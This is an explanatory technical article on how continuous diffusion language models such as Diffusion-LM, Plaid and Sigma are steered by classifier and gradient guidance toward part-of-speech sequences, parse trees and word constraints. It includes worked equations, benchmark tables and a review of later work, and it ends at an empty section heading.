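# Classifier and gradient guidance for syntax and word constraints in continuous diffusion language models

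## How a continuous diffusion model writes text, and where guidance acts

A continuous diffusion language model starts with a random vector for each position in the text and removes noise over many small steps until the vectors correspond to words. It converts the vectors into tokens, the words and word pieces of its vocabulary, only at the end. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, from left to right, each conditional on the tokens before it.

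Guidance steers the diffusion process toward text with a chosen property, such as a particular parse tree or the presence of the word "Japanese". At each step, the half-finished text gets a score that estimates how likely the final text is to have the property. Guidance then moves the vectors slightly along the gradient of that score, the direction in which it rises fastest. The language model's weights don't change, so a new target requires a new score but no retraining of the language model. Researchers call this plug-and-play control.

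Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) combined the two ideas for text in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*. Their 80-million-parameter model, Diffusion-LM, was, as far as they knew, the first to apply continuous diffusion to language. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023) introduced Plaid in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*. Plaid is larger than Diffusion-LM and uses a different training objective, and several continuous models from 2026 descend from it.

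### Words as vectors

Diffusion-LM stores one embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, so a text of *n* tokens becomes *n* rows of *d* numbers. Li and colleagues worked with sequences of 64 tokens. They set *d* to 16 for a collection of 50,000 restaurant reviews, which makes each review a point in a space of 64 × 16 = 1,024 dimensions. They used *d* = 128 for 98,000 five-sentence stories with a vocabulary of 11,000 words.

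Training sets the values in the table along with the rest of the network. Li and colleagues also tried random vectors and pre-trained word embeddings, but both did worse. In the learned table, words of the same part of speech tend to sit near one another. Gulrajani and Hashimoto point out that, as noise is removed, tokens whose embeddings lie far apart become distinguishable earlier than close neighbours. If both observations hold in one model, the part of speech at a position should become clear before the exact word does. A syntax score could then use part-of-speech information well before any word is recognisable.

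### Adding noise and removing it

In training, the model learns from texts that a fixed procedure has spoiled with noise. Write $x_0$ for the clean vectors of a whole text and $x_t$ for the latent, the noisy version of all of them at step $t$. One noising step is

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right).$$

The step shrinks every number slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. With $\beta_t = 0.02$, a coordinate of 1.00 becomes 0.99 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Diffusion-LM has 2,000 such steps, after which almost nothing of the text remains. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is again Gaussian, a single formula reaches any step directly:

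$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$. At the point where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the latent holds half of the original signal plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

The denoiser is a transformer, $f_\theta(x_t, t)$, that takes the latent $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and predicts the clean vectors at all positions at once. The main term in its training loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the true clean vectors $x_0$, $\|f_\theta(x_t,t) - x_0\|^2$.

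Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;f_\theta(x_t,t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon.$$

At each step, the model predicts the finished text, then adds back slightly less noise than before. Generating the text in a single step would work poorly, because the best prediction from pure noise is roughly an average over all the texts the model has learned. Each step narrows down the possible texts, so the next prediction is more precise.

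Other models use a variant that keeps part of the current latent. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, give the exact form for RePlaid, their modernised Plaid. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of signal and $\sigma_t$ the share of noise, with $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, and let $\hat x_0$ be the denoiser's prediction. A step from time $t$ to a less noisy time $s$ then draws from

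$$\mathcal{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_{t|s}\,\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,x_t + \frac{\alpha_s\,\sigma_{t|s}^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\hat x_0,\ \ \frac{\sigma_{t|s}^2\,\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,I\right),$$

where $\alpha_{t|s}$ is the signal share at $t$ divided by the signal share at $s$, and $\sigma_{t|s}^2$, the variance of the noise that training adds between the two times, works out at $1 - \alpha_{t|s}^2$. If the signal share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the new latent is about 0.42 of the old one plus 0.55 of the prediction, with fresh noise of variance 0.25.

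Plaid also changed how the denoiser makes its prediction. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the predicted vector is the average of all token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. For example, suppose "cheap" has the embedding (1, 0) and "good" has (0, 1). If the denoiser gives "cheap" a probability of 0.7 and "good" 0.3, it predicts the vector (0.7, 0.3). Token probabilities are therefore available at every step, before any tokens are chosen, and Plaid's token guidance computes its score from them.

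### Rounding, and why it can fail

After the last step the model has to turn vectors into words. Rounding does this position by position, by taking the token with the highest probability given the final vector:

$$\hat w_i = \arg\max_{w}\ p_\theta(w \mid x_0^{(i)}).$$

This step matters because, as Li and colleagues found, the final vectors often did not settle on a single word's embedding. They attributed this to the usual training objective from image generation, in which the network predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner latent. Under that objective, the requirement that a vector coincide with one word's embedding matters only in the last few steps, a small part of the total loss. Their main remedy was the objective given above, in which the network predicts $x_0$ itself at every noise level. Predicting the noise $\epsilon$, a more common choice in image work, gave usable text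 with small embeddings but quickly collapsed with larger ones.

They added a second remedy at generation time, the clamping trick. Before the model puts the noise back, it replaces each predicted vector by the nearest embedding in the table:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\mathrm{Clamp}\big(f_\theta(x_t,t)\big) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon.$$

In the toy table, clamping moves (0.7, 0.3) to (1, 0), so the next latent is computed from "cheap" instead of a blend of two adjectives. Early in the process, the model's word predictions are still very uncertain, so clamping then might fix a word too soon. Li and colleagues suggest that users could tune the step at which clamping begins, though they saw little harm from clamping throughout.

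Continuous models developed since Diffusion-LM can still generate vectors that represent no word, because text embeddings do not fill the space around them (*Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility*, 2026). *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Sigma model family. The learned embeddings had 16 dimensions, but over 90% of their variation fell into about five. The team suspected that such crowding makes tokens easy to confuse when the model takes few steps or computes at low precision, so they added a penalty that spreads the embeddings over a sphere. With 32 steps per block of text, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 60.45 to 63.40. This is consistent with the team's suspicion but does not prove it, since they made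 some smaller training changes at the same time.

Rounding can weaken guidance's control over the text because the score is computed on the latent vector, not on the word it rounds to. A latent between two embeddings may score acceptably and still round to the wrong word.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Let $c$ stand for the target, for instance "this text has the following parse tree". The user wants samples from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of texts that meet the target, but has a model only of $p(x)$, texts in general. Bayes' rule connects the two:

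$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}.$$

Take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $\log p(c)$ does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x).$$

The first term points toward more probable text, whether or not it meets the target, and the frozen diffusion model already supplies it. At noise level $t$ it equals $(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 - x_t)/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, which is the direction from the current latent $x_t$ to the denoiser's prediction $\hat x_0$, scaled for the noise level. Guidance adds only the second term, which comes from outside the diffusion model and points toward text more likely to meet the target. Where small changes to the latent don't affect the probability of meeting the target, this term is zero and sampling proceeds as it would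 without guidance.

The split came to text from image generation. Song and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the denoising process for a conditional image with the same sum of two gradients. To get the second gradient, they added noise at random levels to labelled images and trained a classifier to predict the label from the noisy image and the noise level. They did this because a classifier trained only on clean images is of little use on a latent that is mostly noise. With the new classifier, they generated pictures of a chosen class, such as cars or horses, from a model trained without class labels.

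Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, who also credit earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, turned the sum into a simple recipe. Without guidance, each step draws the next latent from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Near $\mu$ they approximate $\log p(c \mid x)$ by a straight line with slope $g$. Adding a straight line to the logarithm of a Gaussian gives another Gaussian of the same width with a shifted centre, so the guided step draws from

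$$\mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,g,\ \Sigma).$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. For one coordinate with $\mu = 0.50$, $\Sigma = 0.04$ and $g = 3$, a scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.62 and a scale of 10 moves it to 1.70. The straight-line approximation is good when each step is small compared with the curvature of the score, that is, when there are many steps.

Bayes' rule gives $s = 1$, but Dhariwal and Nichol found this scale too small. The classifier assigned the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like members of that class. Larger scales raised the probability close to 100%, and the images then matched the class. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is equivalent to raising $p(c \mid x)$ to the power $s$. If one sample is three times as likely as another to meet the target, a scale of 10 raises that ratio from 3 to $3^{10}$, about 59,000.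 Larger scales also reduced diversity, which they measured by recall. It fell from 0.65 at scale 1 to 0.44 at scale 10.

Li and colleagues applied the same sum to sequences of word vectors, using a classifier trained on Diffusion-LM's latents. They add the classifier's gradient at every denoising step, so it can shape the whole sentence while the noise is high and single words when it is low.

### No discrete prefix until the end

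An autoregressive model computes a probability for every candidate token before it emits one. Suppose the candidates are "cheap" with 0.6, "good" with 0.3 and "busy" with 0.1, and the user has forbidden "cheap". The software around the model sets the probability of "cheap" to zero, rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25, and samples from those. "Cheap" then cannot appear at that position, whatever its original probability. This method, called token masking, depends on the text so far consisting of actual tokens and on each new token being chosen in a single step, where the software can block it.

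A continuous diffusion model has no intermediate step at which a word can be struck out. Halfway through, a position holds a noisy vector that leans toward "cheap" and several other words. Guidance can weaken the lean toward "cheap" but cannot exclude the word. The model chooses tokens only at rounding, when the rest of the sentence has already formed around the word. Clamping does not change this, because the next step adds noise to the clamped word again, and the following prediction may be a different word.

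For example, PlaidQ holds the embeddings of the user's prompt fixed and starts every other position from noise (Peng, Zheng and Zhang, 2026, *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps—or One*). It updates all those positions together at each step, and a single rounding pass after the last step produces the whole program.

Sigma writes in blocks of 32 tokens, rounding each block when its denoising ends and conditioning the next block on the result. Software could inspect the discrete prefix between blocks, but within a block, as in PlaidQ, there is no discrete prefix to inspect. Sigma also has an autoregressive output, trained alongside the diffusion part. In a faster mode, the diffusion part drafts 32 tokens and the autoregressive part keeps them only up to the first mismatch with its own choices, so the final text is ordinary autoregressive text.

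Choosing tokens late also has an advantage, because a diffusion model can still adjust the beginning of a sentence to suit its end. This is useful for a constraint that involves both, such as a parse tree. An autoregressive model chooses words in order, so a method that steers it from left to right cannot go back to repair a bad start.

### The continuous models of 2026

The dominant diffusion language models are discrete. They corrupt text by masking or swapping tokens, so they have no real-valued latent for a gradient to adjust. Continuous models trailed them for years, largely because they needed more compute. Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated that their continuous model Plaid needed about 64 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. Their largest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on six standard datasets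 but lost to the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on all six.

In May 2026, the RePlaid study by Yang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 20 times, compared with 14 times for a well-known masked diffusion model. Some of the improvement comes from a fairer comparison, since they gave all the models the same data, training budget and network design. RePlaid still trails an autoregressive transformer on quality. Its perplexity on a standard web-text corpus is at most 22.1, compared with 17.5 for the transformer (lower is better).

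PlaidQ, with 0.7 billion parameters, followed in September. Peng and colleagues built it by reusing the trained layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small autoregressive model, as the denoiser. They report that PlaidQ, using 128 denoising steps, solves 19.0% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 12.2% of those in MBPP at the first attempt, compared with 20.8% and 16.7% for Open-dCoder, a discrete diffusion model of similar size. When distilled to 16 steps, PlaidQ solves 31.8% of HumanEval within ten attempts, compared with 28.6% for the undistilled model using 128 or more steps.

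Sigma, published in October with public weights, is much larger, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its developers say earlier continuous models had stayed below 2 billion. Sigma also starts from autoregressive weights. The 8-billion version averages 71.2 on the six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 70.2 for NVIDIA's own masked diffusion model of the same size and 69.8 for the autoregressive model it started from. To reach that score, it needs 256 steps per 32-token block, or eight passes through the network per token.

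*On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists other approaches. Some models run diffusion on GPT-2's contextual vectors, each of which reflects the surrounding words as well as the word itself. Hybrid models combine discrete and continuous noise.

PlaidQ and Sigma both use a kind of steering called classifier-free guidance, which is easy to confuse with the kind derived above. The model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

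$$\hat x_0^{\,w} = \hat x_0(\varnothing) + w\,\big[\hat x_0(c) - \hat x_0(\varnothing)\big].$$

$c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ means no prompt, and $w$ is the guidance strength. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions can replace $\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$, so no classifier is needed. Yang and colleagues set $w$ to 2 or 3 for Sigma and combine it with score temperature, which rescales each prediction to sharpen it. Both settings make the text follow the prompt more closely, but neither provides a way to add a separate score, such as one a parser assigns to a tree.

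A user could still add such a score to either model, since both have the continuous latents that a gradient needs. The undistilled versions look like the safer choice, because guidance acts once per step and the image-generation method assumes small steps. A student model distilled to four or eight steps takes very large ones.

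## Steering toward a part-of-speech sequence or a parse tree

A syntactic target fixes the grammar of a text and leaves the choice of words open. It may be a sequence of parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb, adjective, noun, or a constituency tree, which groups the words into nested phrases. Li and colleagues steered Diffusion-LM toward both, and toward a smaller target that specifies only the type and position of one phrase. For all three they used classifier guidance, in which a separate network provides the score.

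### Turning a grammatical target into a score

For parts of speech, the separate network is a tagger. Li and colleagues gave it the architecture of BERT-base, a widely used transformer for analysing text, and trained it on the latents of the diffusion process. It takes the noisy vectors for the whole sequence and outputs, at each position, a probability for every part of speech. The score of a target sequence $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tags:

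$$\log p(c \mid x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid x_t).$$

Suppose the target is determiner, noun, verb, and the tagger gives these tags probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The score is −0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43 for the whole sequence. The gradient is largest for the tag with the lowest probability. If the tagger's raw output for a target tag with probability $p$ rises slightly, the tag's log-probability rises by $1-p$ times as much, which is 0.4 times for the noun and 0.1 times for the determiner.

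For trees, the network is a constituency parser. For every span, or run of consecutive words, it outputs a probability for each phrase label and for "not a constituent". The score is again a sum of log-probabilities, now over all the spans. "The Twenty Two has great food" has six words and therefore 21 spans. A simple tree for it labels four of them: the whole sentence, the noun phrase "The Twenty Two", the verb phrase "has great food" and the noun phrase "great food". The other 17 spans should not be phrases, and their log-probabilities count too, so a text scores lower both for forming phrases that the target lacks and for failing to form phrases that the target has.

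The single-phrase target uses the same parser but keeps only one term of the sum. For example, (3, 5, PP) specifies a prepositional phrase at positions 3 to 5, counting from zero. Diffusion-LM met this target with "The Plough, near Café Rouge, is a high priced fast food pub", where the first comma is at position 2.

The same tagger works for every tag sequence and the same parser for every tree, so the target can change from sentence to sentence without retraining. A new kind of target, however, requires training a new network. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) treats this training as the main drawback of classifier guidance and avoids it for regular expressions by using a score that needs no added classifier.

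### The guided denoising step

At each step, guidance should draw the next latent from $p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, the model's distribution given the target. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\,p(c \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$. Li and colleagues drop $x_t$ from the second factor. They assume that the noisier latent holds no further information about the target once the cleaner one is known. The classifier then needs only one latent as input, and the procedure is as follows:

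1. The denoiser takes $x_t$ and produces a candidate for the next latent, $x_{t-1}$.
2. The tagger or parser computes $\log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$.
3. An optimiser called Adagrad changes $x_{t-1}$ so as to raise $\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$. It makes three updates and recomputes the gradient each time.
4. The changed latent becomes the input to the next denoising step.

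After 200 such steps, rounding turns the vectors into words.

The image methods that inspired this procedure take one gradient step per denoising step and have no separate term for sample quality. Li and colleagues found that text needed such a term to stay fluent. They also took three gradient steps per denoising step to strengthen control, and cut the denoising steps from 2,000 to 200 to limit computation.

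The fluency weight $\lambda$ decides how strongly the language model resists the classifier. Since $p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of its logarithm is $-(x_{t-1}-\mu)/\sigma^2$. This is a pull back toward $\mu$, and it grows with the distance the latent has moved. A small $\lambda$ weakens the pull. Dividing the whole objective by $\lambda$ shows the link to the guidance scale of image generation:

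$$\log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log p(c \mid x_{t-1}).$$

A weight of 0.1 thus corresponds to a guidance scale of 10, and a weight of 0.0005 to a scale of 2,000. The correspondence is approximate because three updates usually leave the latent well short of the objective's maximum.

Li and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and four learning rates, from 0.05 to 0.2. They settled on these:

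| Target | Fluency weight λ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Parse tree | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Single span | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Semantic content | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Length | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Semantic content means that the text must mention a given value, such as "Japanese" for the type of food. The two targets that constrain every word received the smallest weight tested, and the target that constrains a single phrase received the largest. This is probably because text to which the language model assigns high probability will almost always deviate from a full tag sequence somewhere, whereas a single phrase leaves most of the sentence free. Both choices lie at the edge of the tested range, so values outside it might have worked better.

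Under Adagrad, the learning rate determines fairly directly how far the latent moves. Plain gradient ascent moves each coordinate by the learning rate times the gradient. Adagrad also divides by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's squared gradients so far. If this sum restarts from zero at each denoising step, the size of the gradient cancels out in the first update, and every coordinate moves by exactly the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, the next two moves are 71% and 58% as long as the first. The latent can therefore move about four times as far per denoising step with the rate of 0.2 for trees as with the rate of 0.05 for parts of speech. When Li and colleagues replaced Adagrad with plain gradient steps, the results depended much more on careful tuning.

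### One position worked by hand

Plain gradient ascent is easier to follow on paper, so this example uses it instead of Adagrad. Consider one position, and let its latent be a single number $x$. The target asks for a noun there, and the tagger's probability for a noun is $p(\text{noun} \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(2x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The model's Gaussian for the next latent has mean −0.2 and variance 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.2, each update is

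$$x \leftarrow x + 0.2\left[\,2\big(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(2x)\big) \;-\; 0.1\cdot\frac{x + 0.2}{0.25}\,\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the classifier's gradient, and the second is the pull back toward the model's mean. Starting from the mean, where the noun probability is 0.40, three updates give:

| Update | Classifier's gradient | Pull toward the mean | New x | New noun probability |
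|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 | −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The classifier's gradient shrinks as the noun becomes more probable, while the pull back toward the model's mean grows as $x$ moves away from it. With many more updates, the two would balance near $x = 0.74$, where the noun probability is 0.81. That point is just under two standard deviations from the mean, so the model might well have produced it without guidance.

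With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the balance would come only at about 2.9. The noun would then be almost certain, but the latent would lie more than six standard deviations from the mean, in a region the model almost never reaches without guidance. The limit of three updates prevents this within any one denoising step. After the updates, the denoiser predicts all positions together from the changed latent. A shift toward a noun at one position can therefore change the words predicted on either side of it, so a score made of separate terms can influence the whole sentence.

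### Results on restaurant reviews

Li and colleagues tested the method on E2E, a dataset of restaurant reviews. For each kind of target, they drew 200 examples from the validation data and generated 50 texts per example. They measured control on parts of speech as the share of words with the right tag, so a high score does not mean that whole sentences comply. For trees, they ran a parser on the output and computed F1, a score that falls both when the text lacks phrases in the target and when it contains phrases that the target lacks. For single spans, they counted exact matches. Tagger or parser errors affect all three measures. They measured fluency with an lm-score, the perplexity of the output under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the purpose, where lower is better.

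Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with two plug-and-play methods for autoregressive models. FUDGE trains a discriminator to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will meet the target, and uses this prediction to reweight the candidates for each next token. PPLM runs gradient ascent on the language model's internal activations. Its classifier has no information about word positions, so they could apply it only to semantic content, where it reached 9.9%.

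For each kind of target, they also fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on pairs of target and text. This method is not plug-and-play, and they meant it as an upper reference point. They generated text from the fine-tuned models by ordinary sampling and by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each position. The table gives the control score in percent, with the lm-score in brackets.

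| Method | Parts of speech | Parse tree | Single span | Semantic content | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 27.0 (7.96) | 17.9 (3.39) | 54.2 (4.03) | 69.9 (2.83) | 46.9 (3.11) |
| Diffusion-LM | 90.0 (5.16) | 86.0 (3.71) | 93.8 (2.53) | 81.2 (2.55) | 99.9 (2.16) |
| Fine-tuned, sampling | 89.5 (4.72) | 64.8 (5.72) | 26.3 (2.88) | 72.5 (2.87) | 98.1 (3.84) |
| Fine-tuned, beam search | 93.0 (3.31) | 76.4 (3.24) | 54.4 (2.19) | 89.9 (1.78) | 100.0 (1.83) |

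Diffusion-LM scores 63 points higher than FUDGE on parts of speech and 68 points higher on parse trees. It also beats models fine-tuned specifically for the tree and span tasks on those tasks. A fine-tuned model with beam search scores three points higher than Diffusion-LM on parts of speech and produces more fluent text.

The advantage does not come from a better language model. Even after Li and colleagues modified Diffusion-LM to improve its likelihood, its best bound on the reviews was 2.28 nats per token, compared with 1.77 for an autoregressive transformer (lower is better).

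The Diffusion-LM paper attributes FUDGE's difficulty to its left-to-right generation. Once FUDGE has written a wrong word, no continuation can match the full tag sequence or tree, so the discriminator gives every candidate a low probability and provides little guidance. Spans require planning because the right phrase must begin several words ahead, and a discriminator given only the beginning of a text has trouble learning to plan. Diffusion-LM avoids both problems because its classifier scores the whole sentence at every step.

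Two examples show how the models differ when a phrase has the wrong length. In the first, the target tree called for a clause ending in a three-word noun phrase, then a linking word, then a second clause. The fine-tuned model matched the whole tree, with "moderately priced meals" followed by "and". Diffusion-LM wrote a four-word phrase, "family friendly Indian food", but left out the linking word, so the second clause, "Its customer rating is low", still began at the right position. In the second example, the fine-tuned model wrote "The Mill" where the tree required three words. Everything after the name came one position too early, and the rest of the sentence no longer matched. Diffusion-LM wrote a three-word name, "The Rice Boat". Both examples were hand-picked, but they fit the pattern in the scores.

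Guidance can also match a tag sequence but produce unnatural English. For one 14-tag target, Diffusion-LM's output began "Zizzi is a pub providing restaurant Chinese food". Each word has the required tag, but "restaurant Chinese food" is not a natural phrase. Diffusion-LM also has its worst lm-score on the parts-of-speech task. The very small fluency weight probably contributes, but the task is also hard in itself, since even beam search on the fine-tuned model has its worst lm-score there.

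A good lm-score doesn't prove that the text is good either. In *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for continuous diffusion language models, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 15.14 under GPT-2-large for 512 passages of real web text. Replacing them with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage lowered the perplexity to 6.43. Similarly, 50 nearly identical sentences for one target tree could get both a high F1 and a low lm-score.

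### Two targets at once, and the running time

A user can target two properties together by adding their log-probabilities and taking the gradient of the sum. Li and colleagues combined semantic content with each of the full syntactic targets. Their semantic classifier was a small autoregressive network trained to predict a field and its value from the text, such as the field "food" and the value "Japanese". They compared the result with FUDGE and with a product of two fine-tuned models, which multiplies the models' token probabilities.

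| Targets combined | Measure | Diffusion-LM | FUDGE | Product of fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and tree | Content | 69.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Content and tree | Tree | 74.8 | 15.4 | 29.2 |
| Content and tree | lm-score | 5.92 | 3.52 | 2.77 |
| Content and parts of speech | Content | 63.7 | 64.5 | 29.4 |
| Content and parts of speech | Parts of speech | 69.1 | 24.1 | 10.5 |
| Content and parts of speech | lm-score | 3.46 | 3.52 | 2.97 |

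When semantic content and syntax are controlled together, Diffusion-LM keeps far more of the syntax than the alternatives do, but it scores lower on both than when it controls each alone. With a parse tree, the content score falls from 81.2 to 69.8 and the tree score from 86.0 to 74.8, and the text becomes much less fluent. With parts of speech, the scores fall further, by 17.5 points on content and 20.9 on tags, and FUDGE scores slightly higher on content. However, the lm-score, which measures fluency, is better than for parts of speech alone.

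Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a required value needs particular words and a tag sequence may have no suitable place for them. The rest probably occurs because the two gradients push a position in different directions, and adding them doesn't determine which target has priority.

Guided generation is slow compared with ordinary text generation but not with other forms of control. It runs the classifier three times at each of 200 denoising steps, or 600 times per batch. Li and colleagues generated 50 samples in about 80 seconds with guided Diffusion-LM, 50 seconds with FUDGE, and 80 minutes with PPLM, which they ran without batching. Even without guidance, Diffusion-LM with 200 steps took seven times as long as an autoregressive model.

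Cutting the number of steps to 200 did little harm on the restaurant reviews but lowered quality on the five-sentence stories, so all 2,000 steps were used for the stories. Three updates at each step would mean 6,000 classifier evaluations, so the 80 seconds are a poor guide to how long it would take to steer more varied text.

### Later work on the same tasks

In *A Cheaper and Better Diffusion Language Model with Soft-Masked Noise*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated these five tasks with a new model, Masked-Diffusion LM. Despite its name, it is a continuous model that adds Gaussian noise to word vectors, so the same gradient guidance applies, including the fluency weight.

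The model adds noise to words in a new order. It rates each word's importance by how characteristic the word is of its sentence and how much information it carries, sorts the words into three groups, and adds noise to the most important group first. Generation reverses this order, so less important words appear early. In one example, "is", "an" and "restaurant" emerged before "Indian", and "Mill" came last. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to predict tokens directly at every step, whereas Diffusion-LM learns to match vectors. In a second version, they replaced the learned embeddings with vectors from a frozen BERT.

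| Model | Parts of speech | Parse tree | Single span | Seconds for 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | 90.0 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 80 |
| Diffusion-LM with BERT | 86.2 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 920 |
| Masked-Diffusion LM | 91.6 | 86.6 | 94.7 | 68 |
| Masked-Diffusion LM with BERT | 92.9 | 89.7 | 95.8 | 700 |

The improvements without BERT are small, between 0.6 and 1.6 points. The scores for Diffusion-LM, FUDGE and PPLM are identical to the published ones, which suggests that Chen and colleagues copied them rather than rerunning the older systems. If so, part of the gap could come from different samples of 200 targets. If the F1 for individual targets had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 200 targets would have a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than the difference on trees.

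The comparison of training times also needs care. Chen and colleagues report 3.4 hours for their model and 8.0 for Diffusion-LM, but Li and colleagues report that training on the reviews takes about five hours on a single A100 processor.

BERT's vectors made Diffusion-LM worse on every syntactic task but made Masked-Diffusion LM better. They have 768 dimensions, compared with 16 in Diffusion-LM's own embeddings for the reviews. The training objective seems to explain much of the difference. When Chen and colleagues trained Masked-Diffusion LM to match vectors, its tree score with BERT was 84.1, and training it to predict tokens instead raised the score to 89.7. Without BERT, the same change added only 0.4 points. In a large space, there is a greater risk that the final vector does not clearly correspond to one word, and training on tokens seems to reduce that risk. It is less clear how much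 the new order of noise contributes to syntax, since they compared types of noise only on semantic content.

Crowd workers also ranked the four systems by fluency and control together, using 50 sentences per task. On trees, the version with BERT had an average rank of 1.16, compared with 3.16 for Diffusion-LM. Agreement among the workers was moderate. The difference between the two systems is clearer in these rankings than in the automatic scores, but the BERT version takes nearly nine times as long as Diffusion-LM to generate text.

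Classifier guidance for syntax has since appeared in machine translation. *A Study on English Translation Syntactic Reconstruction and Diversity Generation* (Wang and Zhao, August 2026) describes an English–Chinese system that applies diffusion to a 256-dimensional latent representation of the sentence. A classifier distinguishes 12 types of syntax, and its gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale of 7.5, steers each denoising step toward the chosen type. A second mechanism corrects the latent whenever its meaning drifts too far from the source sentence. Wang and Zhao report that removing the guidance raised serious failures from 2.3% to 12.6% of outputs and lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 41.3 to 35.2.

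These numbers are weak evidence for syntactic control. Wang and Zhao measure how much the structures of different translations vary, but not how often a translation has the type of syntax they asked for. Variety was slightly higher without guidance (0.92) than with it (0.87). As they describe it, the guidance includes a correction for meaning as well as the syntax classifier, so the drop in failures may have little to do with syntax.

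The article also appears carelessly prepared. Its index terms, which include LightGBM and economic efficiency, belong to a different subject. It describes the noise schedule as both cosine and linear, and it mentions a test of guidance scales from 1 to 15 without giving the results. Until someone reproduces the system, the article is best treated as a description of a design.

Work on autoregressive models challenges the conclusions of 2022 more strongly. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bayes' rule, as guidance does, but replaces the gradient with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many weighted candidate texts in parallel, word by word. A tagger that encodes a tree as two tags per word estimates how well each partial text fits the target.

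If the next word comes straight from the language model and lowers the estimate from 0.4 to 0.1, the candidate keeps a quarter of its weight. From time to time, the method draws a new set of candidates in proportion to their weights, copying promising texts and dropping poor ones.

With this method, GPT2-large's F1 on target trees rose from 12.31 to 93.69, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 35.33 to about 93, without a loss of fluency. Prompting alone was much less reliable. When prompted with a tree that fits "There is always a chance", GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective.

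Xefteri and colleagues did not use the restaurant test, so their score of 93 does not show that their method is better than Diffusion-LM, which scored 86.0. Their result does limit what we can conclude from the older comparison with FUDGE, which failed on trees because it follows one text and cannot recover from a wrong word. A left-to-right method that keeps many texts can discard the ones that go wrong, although it cannot repair them. It also has to generate many candidates, and the ones it keeps tend to be similar because they share a beginning.

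### Syntax as a condition learned in training

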